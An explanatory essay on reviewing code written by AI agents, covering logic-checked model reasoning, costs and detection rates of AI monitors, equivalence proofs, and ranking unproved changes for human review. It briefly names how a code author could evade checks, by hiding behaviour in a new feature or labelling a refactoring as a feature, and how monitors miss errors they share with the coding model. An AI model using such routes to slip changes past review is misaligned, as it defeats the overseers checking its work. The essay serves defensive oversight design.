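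A reviewer can also have a program check the model's reasoning. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to do this. A model first judges whether two pieces of code are equivalent and explains why. A model then turns the relevant code into two lists of simple facts, such as "line 6 sets d, but only if c is true". Finally, a logic program checks whether the lists imply that the code is equivalent.

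In one example, the old code calls `has_value()` and the new code calls `IsEmpty()`. The model treated the two functions as always returning opposite results and wrongly concluded that the two versions were equivalent. The logic program includes no assumptions about functions with different names, so it rejected the claim.

Sistla and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 20 pairs of code, and the model misjudged eight. It claimed that 12 pairs were equivalent, and six of these claims were wrong. The check rejected all six, but it also rejected three correct claims. The three claims that passed were all correct. The check missed the model's other two mistakes, which were not claims of equivalence.

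These results are encouraging for such a small test, but the method has a serious gap because it doesn't check that the listed facts match the code. A model that leaves out the line with the exempt account could produce a flawless argument about the remaining lines. Sistla and colleagues suggest extracting the facts with compiler or program-analysis tools, but leave this for future work.

### What a review costs

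Working time is usually the most expensive part of a review, and AI monitors don't necessarily reduce it. In a controlled experiment cited by Yang and colleagues, expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems, but they took just as long and did not find a greater number of serious problems. In a study of 4,335 changes at a company, developers acted on many of the AI's comments but complained about faulty and irrelevant ones, and changes took longer on average to complete.

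A monitor's computing cost depends heavily on its setup. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a prompt that encouraged the monitor to explore more of the project improved detection by up to 5.8 percent and cost 10 percent more. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7 percent but cost more than five times as much. More reasoning raised one configuration's detection rate from 36 to 57 percent, at 23 times the cost. It therefore makes sense to improve the prompt before paying for more agents or longer reasoning.

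Oliveira and colleagues ran a small local model on a desktop computer. Three runs on 217 changes took nearly nine hours, or about 50 seconds per answer. An equivalence check can take a few seconds for a GPU kernel or many hours for a few hundred lines of C. But when the check succeeds, nobody has to reread the code to confirm that its behavior is unchanged, whereas someone has to spend time on every warning from a monitor.

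### Illustration: 200 changes in one week

The numbers here are invented, except for the share of successful proofs. Suppose AI agents submit 200 changes to a company's software in a week. Of these, 80 should leave its behavior unchanged and 120 should alter it. The company runs an equivalence check on the 80 and proves 94 percent of them, which is the rate that R2C2 achieved on short C programs:

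80 × 0.94 ≈ 75 changes proved
200 − 75 = 125 changes left

The remaining 125 consist of 120 intended changes in behavior and 5 changes with no proof.

The 94 percent figure is optimistic for ordinary software, because R2C2's programs were mostly small exercises, while a change at a company may involve a database, several threads and thousands of lines of older code. The model that translated the exercises also had no reason to make its code hard to check. If the company could prove equivalence for only half of the 80 changes, 160 changes would still need review, and even a perfect checker would leave the 120 that are meant to change behavior.

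The remaining changes are also riskier, because an author who wants to hide something can put it in a new feature, where the check doesn't apply. An author who labels their own changes can also call a refactoring a feature to avoid the check, so the person who requested the change should decide which kind it is.

### Dividing up the remaining changes

People should spend their time on questions that neither a checker nor a monitor can settle: whether the request makes sense, whether the specification expresses it, and whether somebody wanted each reported difference. A semantic diff can help with the last question. People should also choose the reference program and the scope of the check, since a mistake in either could affect all 75 proofs.

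AI monitors can rank the unproved changes so that people read the most suspicious ones first. Suppose reviewers have time to read 30 of the 125 closely, and they notice the problem in half of the bad changes they read. Braz and colleagues measured a rate close to this when people were looking for flaws. If reviewers choose the 30 at random, they have a 12 percent chance of catching any particular bad change (30/125 × 0.5). If they read the monitor's top 30 instead, and a bad change is among them 85 percent of the time, the chance rises to about 42 percent (0.85 × 0.5).

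That is a large improvement, but more than half of the bad changes would still get through, so a low rank should never count as a pass. For code that handles money or private data, an unproved change should wait until somebody has read it, even if that slows the project down. For less important code, a company might reasonably accept low-ranked changes that pass their tests.

Several precautions make the ranking more reliable. The monitor should come from a different developer than the coding model, because the two are then less likely to miss the same problems. It should work from the requester's description of the change, not the coding model's. It should also try to produce an input that shows the problem, so that a reviewer can run the code instead of judging an argument. People should also read a few randomly chosen low-ranked changes, since a monitor that shares the coding model's mistakes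 will rank the changes containing them as safe.

Somebody also has to check that people really do their part of the review. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. Bodkin and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people check automated systems more carefully when they feel accountable for the outcome. A company could audit specifications the same way. For the fee function, an auditor might ask what fee the specification requires for a payment of 99 cents. The answer is zero, because the division rounds down.
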